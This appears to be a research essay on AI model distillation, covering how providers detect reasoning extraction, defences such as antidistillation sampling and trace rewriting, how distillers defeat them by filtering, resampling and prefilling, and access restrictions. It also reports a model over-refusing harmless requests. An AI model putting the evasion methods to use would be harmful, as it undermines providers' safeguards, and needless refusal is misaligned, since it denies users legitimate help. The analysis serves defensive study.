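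Anthropic says one kind of classifier, which blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. If that rate applies to each request, it could still annoy heavy users. At 0.1%, a programmer who sends 300 requests a day would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm each day, and would average about six over 20 working days.

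So it makes sense to block the request and leave the account open until there is more evidence. The share of an account's requests that the classifier flags is good evidence. For the honest programmer, that share is one in a thousand. A reseller can lower its share by mixing extraction attempts with ordinary requests, but if the classifier still flags one request in ten, that is a hundred times the honest programmer's rate.

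Anthropic now sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, instead of imposing a low cap on everyone. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so repeated attempts cost money. Honest customers pay too when these safeguards block their requests by mistake.

Distillers who only want Claude's visible answers are harder to catch. A request to fix a bug looks the same whether the customer wants the fix or a training example, so a classifier that checks one request at a time has almost no evidence of distillation. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Reviewers can consider the whole account, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations a day.

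### What detection has achieved

Detection has ended some campaigns, but usually after they had collected a lot of model outputs. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and counted over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

OpenAI took four weeks to stop the July campaign, and most of the suspicious users appeared in the last few days. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators never broke its encryption or got into stored conversations, so alarms designed for break-ins would have had little to detect. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw they had used, tightened sign-up and expanded its network monitoring. Fixing the flaw probably mattered most, since new accounts could no longer exploit it.

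Anthropic has had the best results so far. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), the company says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Wallstreetcn adds that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

Closing distillers' accounts quickly does more than a low cap would, and honest customers don't notice it. R1's fine-tuning set had 800,000 responses. To collect that many, a distiller needs about 1,200 accounts if each gets through 670 exchanges before it is closed, but about 13,000 if each gets through only 60. At $100 an account, that raises the cost of the accounts from about $120,000 to $1.3 million.

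The 90 to 99% figure covers only reasoning tokens, however. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number extracted is 10 to 100 times lower, but distillers may be collecting as many visible answers as before. Anthropic has also restricted access to the hidden reasoning, so the drop can't all be due to detection. And the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have found a method it doesn't know about, the figure overstates the decline.

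Even a real decline of that size may leave enough to train on. A tenth of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three developers in February. A hundredth is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of R1's fine-tuning examples. Still, if providers' defences really did delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, they have hurt at least one distiller.

Blocking distillers also means turning away paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, according to Wallstreetcn. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output). CNAS thinks developers have strong reasons to accept such losses, because helping a competitor would cost them more. Anthropic is less confident that the industry will accept them, and says doing nothing is often easier.

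Anthropic has reason to worry about other providers' defences, because a distiller that can't get much from Claude can try a less protected model. OpenAI has since described its own combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. A distiller would still need only one strong model whose provider or cloud host has weaker defences.

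## Can a provider make its outputs useless for training?

A provider that can't tell distillers from other customers can still change what it sends to everyone. It can leave out the reasoning, choose wording that is less useful for training, or rewrite each response before sending it. It can also quietly give worse answers to accounts it suspects. Researchers have tested versions of all these defences on small student models, usually with mathematics problems. The defences tend to perform well in the papers that propose them but much worse in later papers.

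### Hiding the reasoning

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared some of the simplest defences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation, and Jiang altered the answers in nine ways. Three paraphrased the answers with varying freedom, three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the reasoning. Jiang then fine-tuned a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each altered set and gave every student three tests.

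In 26 of the 27 results, the student kept at least 93% of the score it got when trained on unaltered answers. The exception was mathematics with the reasoning removed, where the score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Removing the reasoning did not lower the programming score, probably because code already shows most of its working.

The "reasoning" that Jiang removed was the working in the teacher's visible answers, because the teacher's thinking mode was off. The student trained on "42" in place of a derivation. Claude, GPT and Gemini hide their reasoning traces but still explain their answers, so a distiller gets much more from them than Jiang's student got from its teacher. The result therefore doesn't directly support the providers' practice of hiding traces. The other 26 results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The student was already a capable chat model, and its scores may have held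 up because it had little to learn from this teacher.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the summaries that providers send in place of the trace. They first used an open-weight teacher so they could compare a Llama student trained on the full traces with one trained on material derived from summaries. The second student did worse after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning closed the gap on the two harder mathematics tests. They then got the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. For Gemini Flash 3.6, they had no full traces to compare with. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found that students gained some ability from commercial models' summaries even without reinforcement learning.

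Hiding the reasoning trace makes it harder for a distiller to obtain. Anthropic describes one developer that sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to extract the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Providers also alter outputs in ways they don't advertise. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences that became public when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in March 2026. One summarises the model's text between tool calls. The other silently adds definitions of tools that don't exist, which could mislead a student model trained on recordings of those sessions.

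### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to let a provider show the full reasoning trace while limiting what a student model can learn from it. A model often has several acceptable next tokens, and the method favours those that would most harm the performance of a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a small stand-in. It first works out which small change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at some task, such as solving mathematics problems, and saves a second copy with that change. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token pushes the stand-in in the bad direction. The harm score for a token $x$ is:

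$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta_P$ is the stand-in's weights, $g$ is the direction that increases its error fastest, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny step. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, then picks each token with a probability proportional to:

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

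The provider sets $\lambda$. At zero, the teacher writes normally. Higher values harm the student more but also make the teacher's text worse. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher normally gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually produces the token that was originally less likely, and this may happen many times in one trace.

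Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the stand-in. With the teacher at 70% accuracy, the student ended up worse than if it had never seen the traces. Raising the teacher's temperature could do the same, but only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The method is a real improvement on that, but 70% is still a large loss, since Allouah and colleagues report that the same teacher without any defence solves 87% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

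Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a teacher switch languages while answering an English question. Allouah and colleagues print a trace about the speed of a spaceship that soon degenerates into repeating the word "raiding".

Savani has since co-written *Hiding in Plain Sight* (April 2026), which acknowledges that the original method often produces broken grammar, nonsense tokens and loops. It proposes a less visible version that accounts for which sentences matter most to the reasoning, and reports that student models still get worse. The paper predates the tests described next, so it doesn't address them.

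### Students that clean up their data

In the original experiment, the student trained on every trace, unedited, which real distillers have no reason to do. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, but deleted repeated passages before training. This change alone brought the student above its untrained level at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

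In a further test, the distiller could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest of five settings. It almost fully recovered at all five when the distiller could also supply the first word of each response and make enough requests. Anthropic has removed that feature from recent Claude models.

Libon and colleagues suggest that a test should allow the distiller as many requests as an honest customer would need. If a defended teacher gets each problem right 70% of the time, a customer who keeps asking until the answer is right needs about 1.4 attempts on average. With an allowance set this way, a distiller recovered almost everything at the stronger settings, because a stronger defence makes honest customers ask more often and so raises the distiller's allowance.

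Allouah and colleagues gave the student a different advantage. Their student estimates how much each trace would help it on a separate set of problems, and gives the helpful ones more weight in training. It needs no extra requests. They also proposed a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ with those of a small stand-in, $p_S$:

$$p(x) \propto p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\, p_S(x)^{\gamma}$$

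The table shows percentages of problems solved and the time the teacher took to write its traces.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
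| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appeared to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points, but the drop was only about 5 points when the student's developer selected the training data. The teacher's accuracy also fell by 5 points. The method takes extra running time because it uses a stand-in model to predict which outputs will harm a student. That extra time would matter less for a very large teacher, provided a stand-in that is tiny by comparison could still predict what harms a large student.

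Product-of-Experts leaves the traces more readable, but it suppresses text wherever the teacher is much more confident than the small model. At the setting used for GSM8K, the small model had 65% of the weight, which was tolerable because small models are fairly good at school mathematics. On a problem that only the best models can solve, the suppressed text would probably include what the customer was paying for.

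### Rewriting the trace

A provider can instead let the teacher write normally and have a second model rewrite the result. Changing only the wording does not make the result less useful for training. Jiang's student scored 69.4% in mathematics after training on the most heavily paraphrased answers, slightly more than with the originals. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites traces while keeping their information, partly by removing the model's self-talk. According to Ma and colleagues, that has only a limited effect on students.

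Ma and colleagues used an automated search to find the instruction to the rewriting model that most reduced the performance of stand-in students while leaving the final answers correct. Students trained on the rewritten traces solved fewer than 20% of the problems on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3%. Performance fell more for more capable students, which is encouraging for anyone defending against a company like Moonshot.

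The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, but the rewriting model was much larger than the teacher, with about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, and could correct the teacher's mistakes. A company defending its best model would have no stronger model to do the rewriting.

Unlike Savani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues tested students that tried to counter the defence. One paraphrased the traces before training and another gave more weight to key steps, but both did even worse than a student trained on the traces as provided. This makes rewriting the most promising of these defences. However, Allouah and colleagues found that it can seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning users see, and Ma and colleagues did not test training methods beyond supervised fine-tuning.

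### What survives reinforcement learning

A serious developer would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which could repair much of the harm. Javaheri and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen student and a teacher three times that size. They applied the sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level.

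All three settings made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher too bad for anyone to pay for. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial model.

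The experiment is small, though, and the choice of student makes it less informative. In the team's main comparison, clean distillation improved this student's final score by only 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone. With so little benefit to remove, it is hard to tell whether the poisoned traces kept all of it or half. The summary experiment is more convincing because it used a Llama model, which gained about 6 points from distillation in the same comparison.

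Still, the criticism of earlier tests is fair, because they measured the student too soon. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the same is true of Anthropic's evaluation in its August 2026 risk report, which also included no reinforcement learning after distillation. A provider that relies on such a test could easily overestimate how safe it is.

### Worse answers for suspected accounts

All of these defences apply to every customer alike. CyberInsider reports that the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommends that providers subtly degrade responses when they are highly confident that an account is distilling. MeriTalk lists this among the advisory's three recommended steps.

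A provider might degrade its answers instead of banning an account because the distiller may not notice. A banned distiller opens another account, but a distiller that gets worse answers may keep paying for bad data. However, according to CyberInsider, the advisory also says that the Chinese campaigns ran quality checks to spot degraded answers.

Occasional wrong answers would do little damage to the student anyway. When Jiang replaced 30% of the training answers with wrong ones, the student's scores in mathematics and programming barely changed, and its conversation score fell only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. A distiller can also discard wrong answers by running the code or checking the result. Traces with correct answers but bad reasoning, like those of Ma and colleagues, would pass such checks. A provider could use them here without worrying much whether the customer finds them readable.

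Subtly degrading outputs for suspicious accounts can harm honest customers whom the provider flags by mistake. A customer who loses an account knows it and can complain, but one who gets subtly worse code may put it into use without noticing. A large provider could put thousands of people in that position even with a very accurate classifier. Resellers make this worse, because one suspicious account may carry requests from many ordinary programmers. The method makes sense only when the provider has far stronger evidence than a classifier's flag.

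### Is an answer that satisfies a customer good enough for a student?

Javaheri and colleagues argue that no general defence of individual responses is likely to work. A mathematician who wants a proof for a paper may ask for the same proof as a distiller who wants to train on it. Leaving out steps harms both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor.

One of Anthropic's allegations fits this argument well. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of ordinary users' conversations with Claude from data vendors and put Claude's answers into its distillation pipeline. The vendors had allegedly got the transcripts from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations.

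But a customer who only wants the result of a calculation needs just "42", and Jiang's student learned badly from answers like that. A bare answer can still be used for training in a way Jiang didn't test. Paired with its question, it makes a reinforcement learning task, because the student can produce its own working and a program can check whether it arrives at 42.

Distillers' efforts to obtain the hidden trace suggest that it makes outputs more useful for training than the visible answers alone. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had moved to a more targeted effort to obtain Claude's reasoning, and by September it was describing similar efforts by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

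So the argument doesn't hold in every case, but it does hold for most of what providers sell. A student model can usually learn something from an answer worth paying for, though less than it would from the full trace. Programming agents are probably the hardest to protect, because customers need to receive every edit and command, and these also show how the model did the job. Experiments give only limited support for this reasoning, since none of the students had more than 7 billion parameters and most of the tests were in mathematics.

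### Refusing a whole field

A provider can avoid supplying useful training data by refusing to answer. This is impractical for programming in general, but Anthropic does it for much of cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, because it considers the danger great enough to justify turning away some legitimate users.

Anthropic says these safeguards made Zhipu give up its attempt to distil Fable's hacking skills. Zhipu's researchers then took hacking challenges they had built from public data on software flaws, had another American developer's best model solve them, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these models expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker. Fable's refusals therefore protected its own hacking skills but left Zhipu able to learn hacking from another developer's model.

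Refusing dangerous questions may also fail to keep a dangerous ability out of a student model that learns from the provider's other answers. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, because general reasoning helps with almost every task and programming help teaches much of what a hacker needs. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after the company removed the cyber-related training data.

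## What would be gained by withholding access as well as weights?

A provider can refuse to help any customer with a particular subject, such as hacking, or it can withhold the whole model from some customers or for some time. It can limit access to a few chosen partners, delay general release, sell only to customers whose identity it has checked, or keep the model for its own staff. Each of these restrictions leaves a distiller with less to train on, but also denies access to honest users. Anthropic tried several of them in 2026, mainly to prevent misuse, and the results are also relevant to distillation.

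### A few chosen partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus. It was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers did. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a little over 40 companies and institutions had access. By June, about 150 did, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

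Limiting access to 150 partner accounts gives a provider about as much protection as it can get while still having customers. A distiller has to be a partner or get in through one, and it can't hide among millions of other accounts. A partner that suddenly asked for a million worked solutions would be easy to spot.

Restricting access didn't keep everyone out, though. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and were still using it regularly two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. This was a bad start for the company's most restricted model, but it wasn't useful distillation, because a few people chatting with a model won't collect anything like the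 800,000 responses in R1's fine-tuning set.

Anthropic's September report on misuse describes no attempt to distil Mythos Preview. Distillers seem to have continued with Opus, the next model down. All 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba took place between 22 April and 5 June, when the public could buy access to Opus but not Mythos. So the restriction may have protected whatever Mythos could do that Opus couldn't, but it didn't protect the other Claude models.

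The public got some of the benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Firefox's makers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. But a private company decided who got this help. Tech Brew pointed out that the forum group had the model before CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. A software company outside the programme had to wait while its competitors fixed their flaws, and attackers could exploit its unfixed flaws in the meantime.

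### Waiting before general release

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June. Anthropic said its safeguards were now strong enough. Partners got Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

Withholding access to a model for nine weeks delays distillers by nine weeks, but it delays every other user as well. Anthropic says Fable updated a 50-million-line codebase for the payments company Stripe in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. Customers who couldn't buy such a model in April had to do that sort of work more slowly, and Anthropic went without the revenue from selling it to them.

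Fable came with a narrower restriction aimed at distillers. When a classifier flags a request as part of a distillation attempt, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This affects customers flagged by mistake less than a ban would. But Anthropic tells users whenever it happens, so distillers learn which requests to reword, and they still get answers from a good teacher model.

Anthropic also requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that goes through other companies' platforms. This should make it easier to find patterns spread over many requests. Some business customers dislike having their data kept, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs".

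Fable's safeguards also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. However, Thinking Machines, an American developer, tested several models on FORTRESS, which mixes requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar. It reported that Fable 5 scored 96% on the harmful requests but only 55% on the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% and 98%.

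In November, Anthropic went back to delaying releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. A model that isn't on sale can't be distilled through an API, so the pause should slow distillers down too. But Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks earlier, stays on sale, so distillers keep the access they already had.

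### Checking who the customer is

Three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, not distillation. It objected that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

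Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A provider that wants to sell only to verified customers therefore has to build the checks long before it needs them.

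The shutdown also makes the White House's claim about Kimi K3 less likely to be true. Fable was available on only about 19 of the 37 days between its launch and K3's release. Three or four of those days were in June, when Moonshot would have had to collect most of the answers. A well-prepared distiller can collect a lot in three days, but Moonshot would have had to start almost as soon as Fable launched.

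Requiring verification would deprive a distiller of cheap anonymous accounts. The distiller would then need a front company with a believable business, or a verified customer willing to resell access. It could also buy transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did. Individuals and small companies without the required documents would lose access, and so would people who have good reasons not to show theirs. The provider would lose their business, and probably that of some customers who find verification too much trouble.

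Anthropic already restricts access to its models' most dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricting Mythos makes sense as a defence against misuse, but it does little against a distiller who wants Claude's programming skills, because Fable has those too.

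### Internal use only

If a developer keeps a model for its own staff, distillers cannot buy the model's answers, but the developer also earns nothing from it to pay for the next one. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when it announced the November pause, and its shareholders might not accept a permanent one.

The developer would still benefit from using the model in its own research. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own work, which could widen their lead even if nobody gets more computing power. The public could not use the model and would have little chance to find out what it can do. This is the worst case for concentration of power, because only the people who already run a leading AI company would have access.

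Internal use can be risky in itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of future ones.

Withholding access might not keep the model's abilities inside the company either. If the developer distils the model into a smaller one for sale, anyone who distils the smaller model learns indirectly from the larger one. A competitor that can't buy the model's answers also has more reason to steal its weights. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around model weights.

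### How much time does it buy?

Epoch AI lists withholding the best models, or selling them only to select customers, among the things that could stop companies with less computing power from keeping up through distillation. A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Start counting when a developer finishes a model. The time until an equally capable open-weight model appears is then about:

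$$t = \min(d + c,\; k + c,\; T)$$

Here $d$ is how long the developer waits before selling access to the model, and $k$ is how long it takes a rival to sell access to one just as good. A distiller needs time $c$ once it can buy the answers, and would need time $T$ without them.

Suppose $c$ is four months and $T$ is ten, in line with the earlier estimate of what distillation saves. With no delay, the open-weight model arrives after four months. If the developer waits two months before selling access, the open-weight model arrives after six. If the developer never sells access but a rival starts selling access to a similar model after three months, the open-weight model arrives after seven. The full ten months applies only if every provider withholds access.

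The ten-month figure is probably too high, because distillers can also learn from older models, but the rival is the bigger problem. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a company acting alone can delay distillers by a few months at most. Meanwhile, it loses customers to the rival, and distillers can switch just as easily, as Zhipu did when Fable wouldn't help it with hacking.

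The US government could hold back all the American providers at once. It came close in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order came with no details of the concern.

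In *2028*, Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and that a larger lead would leave more time for safety. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that lead would come from disrupting distillation, and the paper treats computing power as the most important factor.

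Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, guesses that Anthropic feels able to slow down partly because distillation has become harder and Chinese companies have started to fall behind. If he is right, protecting a model from distillers makes it easier for a developer to be careful with the next one.

Kevin Xu, the investor who thinks cutting Chinese developers off may teach them to lead, doubts that restricted releases would change much. In Interconnected (a different newsletter from Lambert's Interconnects), he writes that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of good training data, while developers inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can use data from the rest of the business. Xu expects that losing access would set the independent companies back temporarily and affect the others less. He thinks Chinese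 companies that pay experts to write training data would soon appear if there were demand, since that industry is far easier to build than one making advanced chipmaking equipment.

Xu wrote this before Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public, and noted that no large technology company had been caught. Anthropic has since attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any independent company. This doesn't prove that Alibaba needed the answers, since it may have found them cheap and convenient, but it suggests that plenty of shopping and payment data can't replace a strong model's solutions to programming problems. Xu is more convincing about the independents, because their setback would last only until someone hired enough experts, which takes money and time.

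### Teachers that anyone can use

Closing every American API would still leave the open-weight models. Thinking Machines released one called Inkling on 15 July 2026, under a licence that lets anyone build on it, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company pre-trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then did a first round of fine-tuning on text generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That round took a small fraction of the computing, most of which went into reinforcement learning with over 30 million attempts.

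The table shows percentage scores that Thinking Machines published with the release. Some of them are the other developers' own figures.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 29.4 | 29.7 | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 50.7 | 54.3 | 62.1 | 80.0 |
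| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming agents) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 |

Inkling did better than Kimi K2.5 on both programming tests, so a model can start from an open-weight teacher and surpass it through reinforcement learning. Inkling was still far behind Fable. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight teacher, was already available. It was 18 points behind Fable on one programming test and only 2 behind on the other. Kimi K3, which came out the day after Inkling, was even stronger.

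Restricting access to a closed model can protect only the abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models was wide when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro narrowed it in October, though its published scores come from Moonshot's own test and are hard to compare with Anthropic's results.

Some of what other models learn from open-weight models may have come from closed models. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in the LessWrong survey. If Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers, then Inkling learned from Claude indirectly, through K2.5, and Thinking Machines broke no agreement with Anthropic. Little of Claude's style seems to have carried over, since Inkling, the control model in the experiment on K3, showed no comparable shift towards Opus.

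In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital finds it absurd that American companies may not train competing models on Claude or GPT, but may train on Chinese models that allegedly learned from them. It proposes that American developers sell training rights to verified companies in the US and allied countries. The developers would meter and audit the access, and could limit it to certain abilities, hold back their newest models, and exclude the most sensitive biology and hacking.

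This would give the provider some revenue and honest companies less reason to depend on Moonshot or Alibaba for teacher models. But Sequoia would also let the buyers publish the weights of the models they train. Moonshot could then download those models and learn from them without opening false accounts. Licences that required buyers to keep their weights private would prevent this, but they wouldn't help the American open-weight models that Sequoia wants to encourage.

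Developers could also stop releasing open-weight models that can serve as teachers. In May, Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed, and Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. After Anthropic's statement, Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro. Even if it published nothing more, people could continue training with the copies they have.

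## What does this mean for pledges not to release weights?

A developer that pledges not to publish its weights usually wants to keep some dangerous ability out of general circulation. Distillation suggests an argument that the pledge can't do this:

1. Developers inside the pledge still sell access to their models.
2. A developer outside the pledge can train on the answers it buys.
3. The model it trains comes close to the original in ability.
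4. The outside developer publishes its weights.

If all four are true, the pledge delays the open release of an ability but doesn't prevent it.

Parts of this argument have been published. Just Security argues that Chinese companies that extract abilities through an API and then open-source the results undermine the business of American developers, who recover the cost of training through subscriptions and API fees. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, noted that many of the companies that distil also publish weights, though he worries more about the Chinese state behind them. Neither discusses pledges. The four-step version and the lag model and payoffs below have no published source, so they deserve more suspicion than work that others have checked.

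### Do the four steps hold?

A developer that withholds its weights can also limit access to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale nine weeks later, and closed developers need the revenue to pay for the next model. Most of them will sell access eventually, so limiting it to partners only delays the point at which outsiders can try to distill the model.

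Training on the answers has become harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the reasoning that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to Zhou, the company now stops customers from editing a conversation's history and separates its models from one another more strictly. Anthropic's *2028* also argues that distilling well takes a minimum amount of computing power, and Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese start-ups in particular are short of computing power and capital. These obstacles reduce the number of developers who can follow, but the argument holds if even one can, and developers can still buy the visible answers.

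The most disputed claim is that the student comes close to its teacher. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) objects that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's strongest. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that example, but Sokhansanj is right that distillation's contribution is uncertain.

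Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. If distillation contributes nothing, they must be keeping up in other ways. Epoch AI suggests several, including gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and attempts to reconstruct a method from public information. A pledge would then delay the release of comparable open-weight models by the same few months, and stopping distillation wouldn't lengthen the delay. The uncertainty about distillation therefore matters when a developer considers adding measures against it to the pledge, but matters much less to whether the pledge works alone.

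A better objection is that the student may lag further behind in the abilities that worry people most. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). That is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's overall average of four months, but it is still only a delay.

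Publishing the weights is the step most likely to fail. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two.

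Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese government's mind about open-weight releases, because it already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change it. Meanwhile, the releases continue. Interconnects reported over the summer that Alibaba's Qwen team had announced its next big model would be open-weight.

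So the argument holds for now, as long as "delays" is read literally. It would fail for every Chinese developer at once if Beijing changed its policy.

### How long is the delay?

Take a developer that would otherwise publish its weights on the day it finishes a model. If it pledges not to, the pledge delays open release until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Leaving out rival sellers for the moment, the formula from the previous section gives that delay as:

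$$t = \min(d + c,\; T)$$

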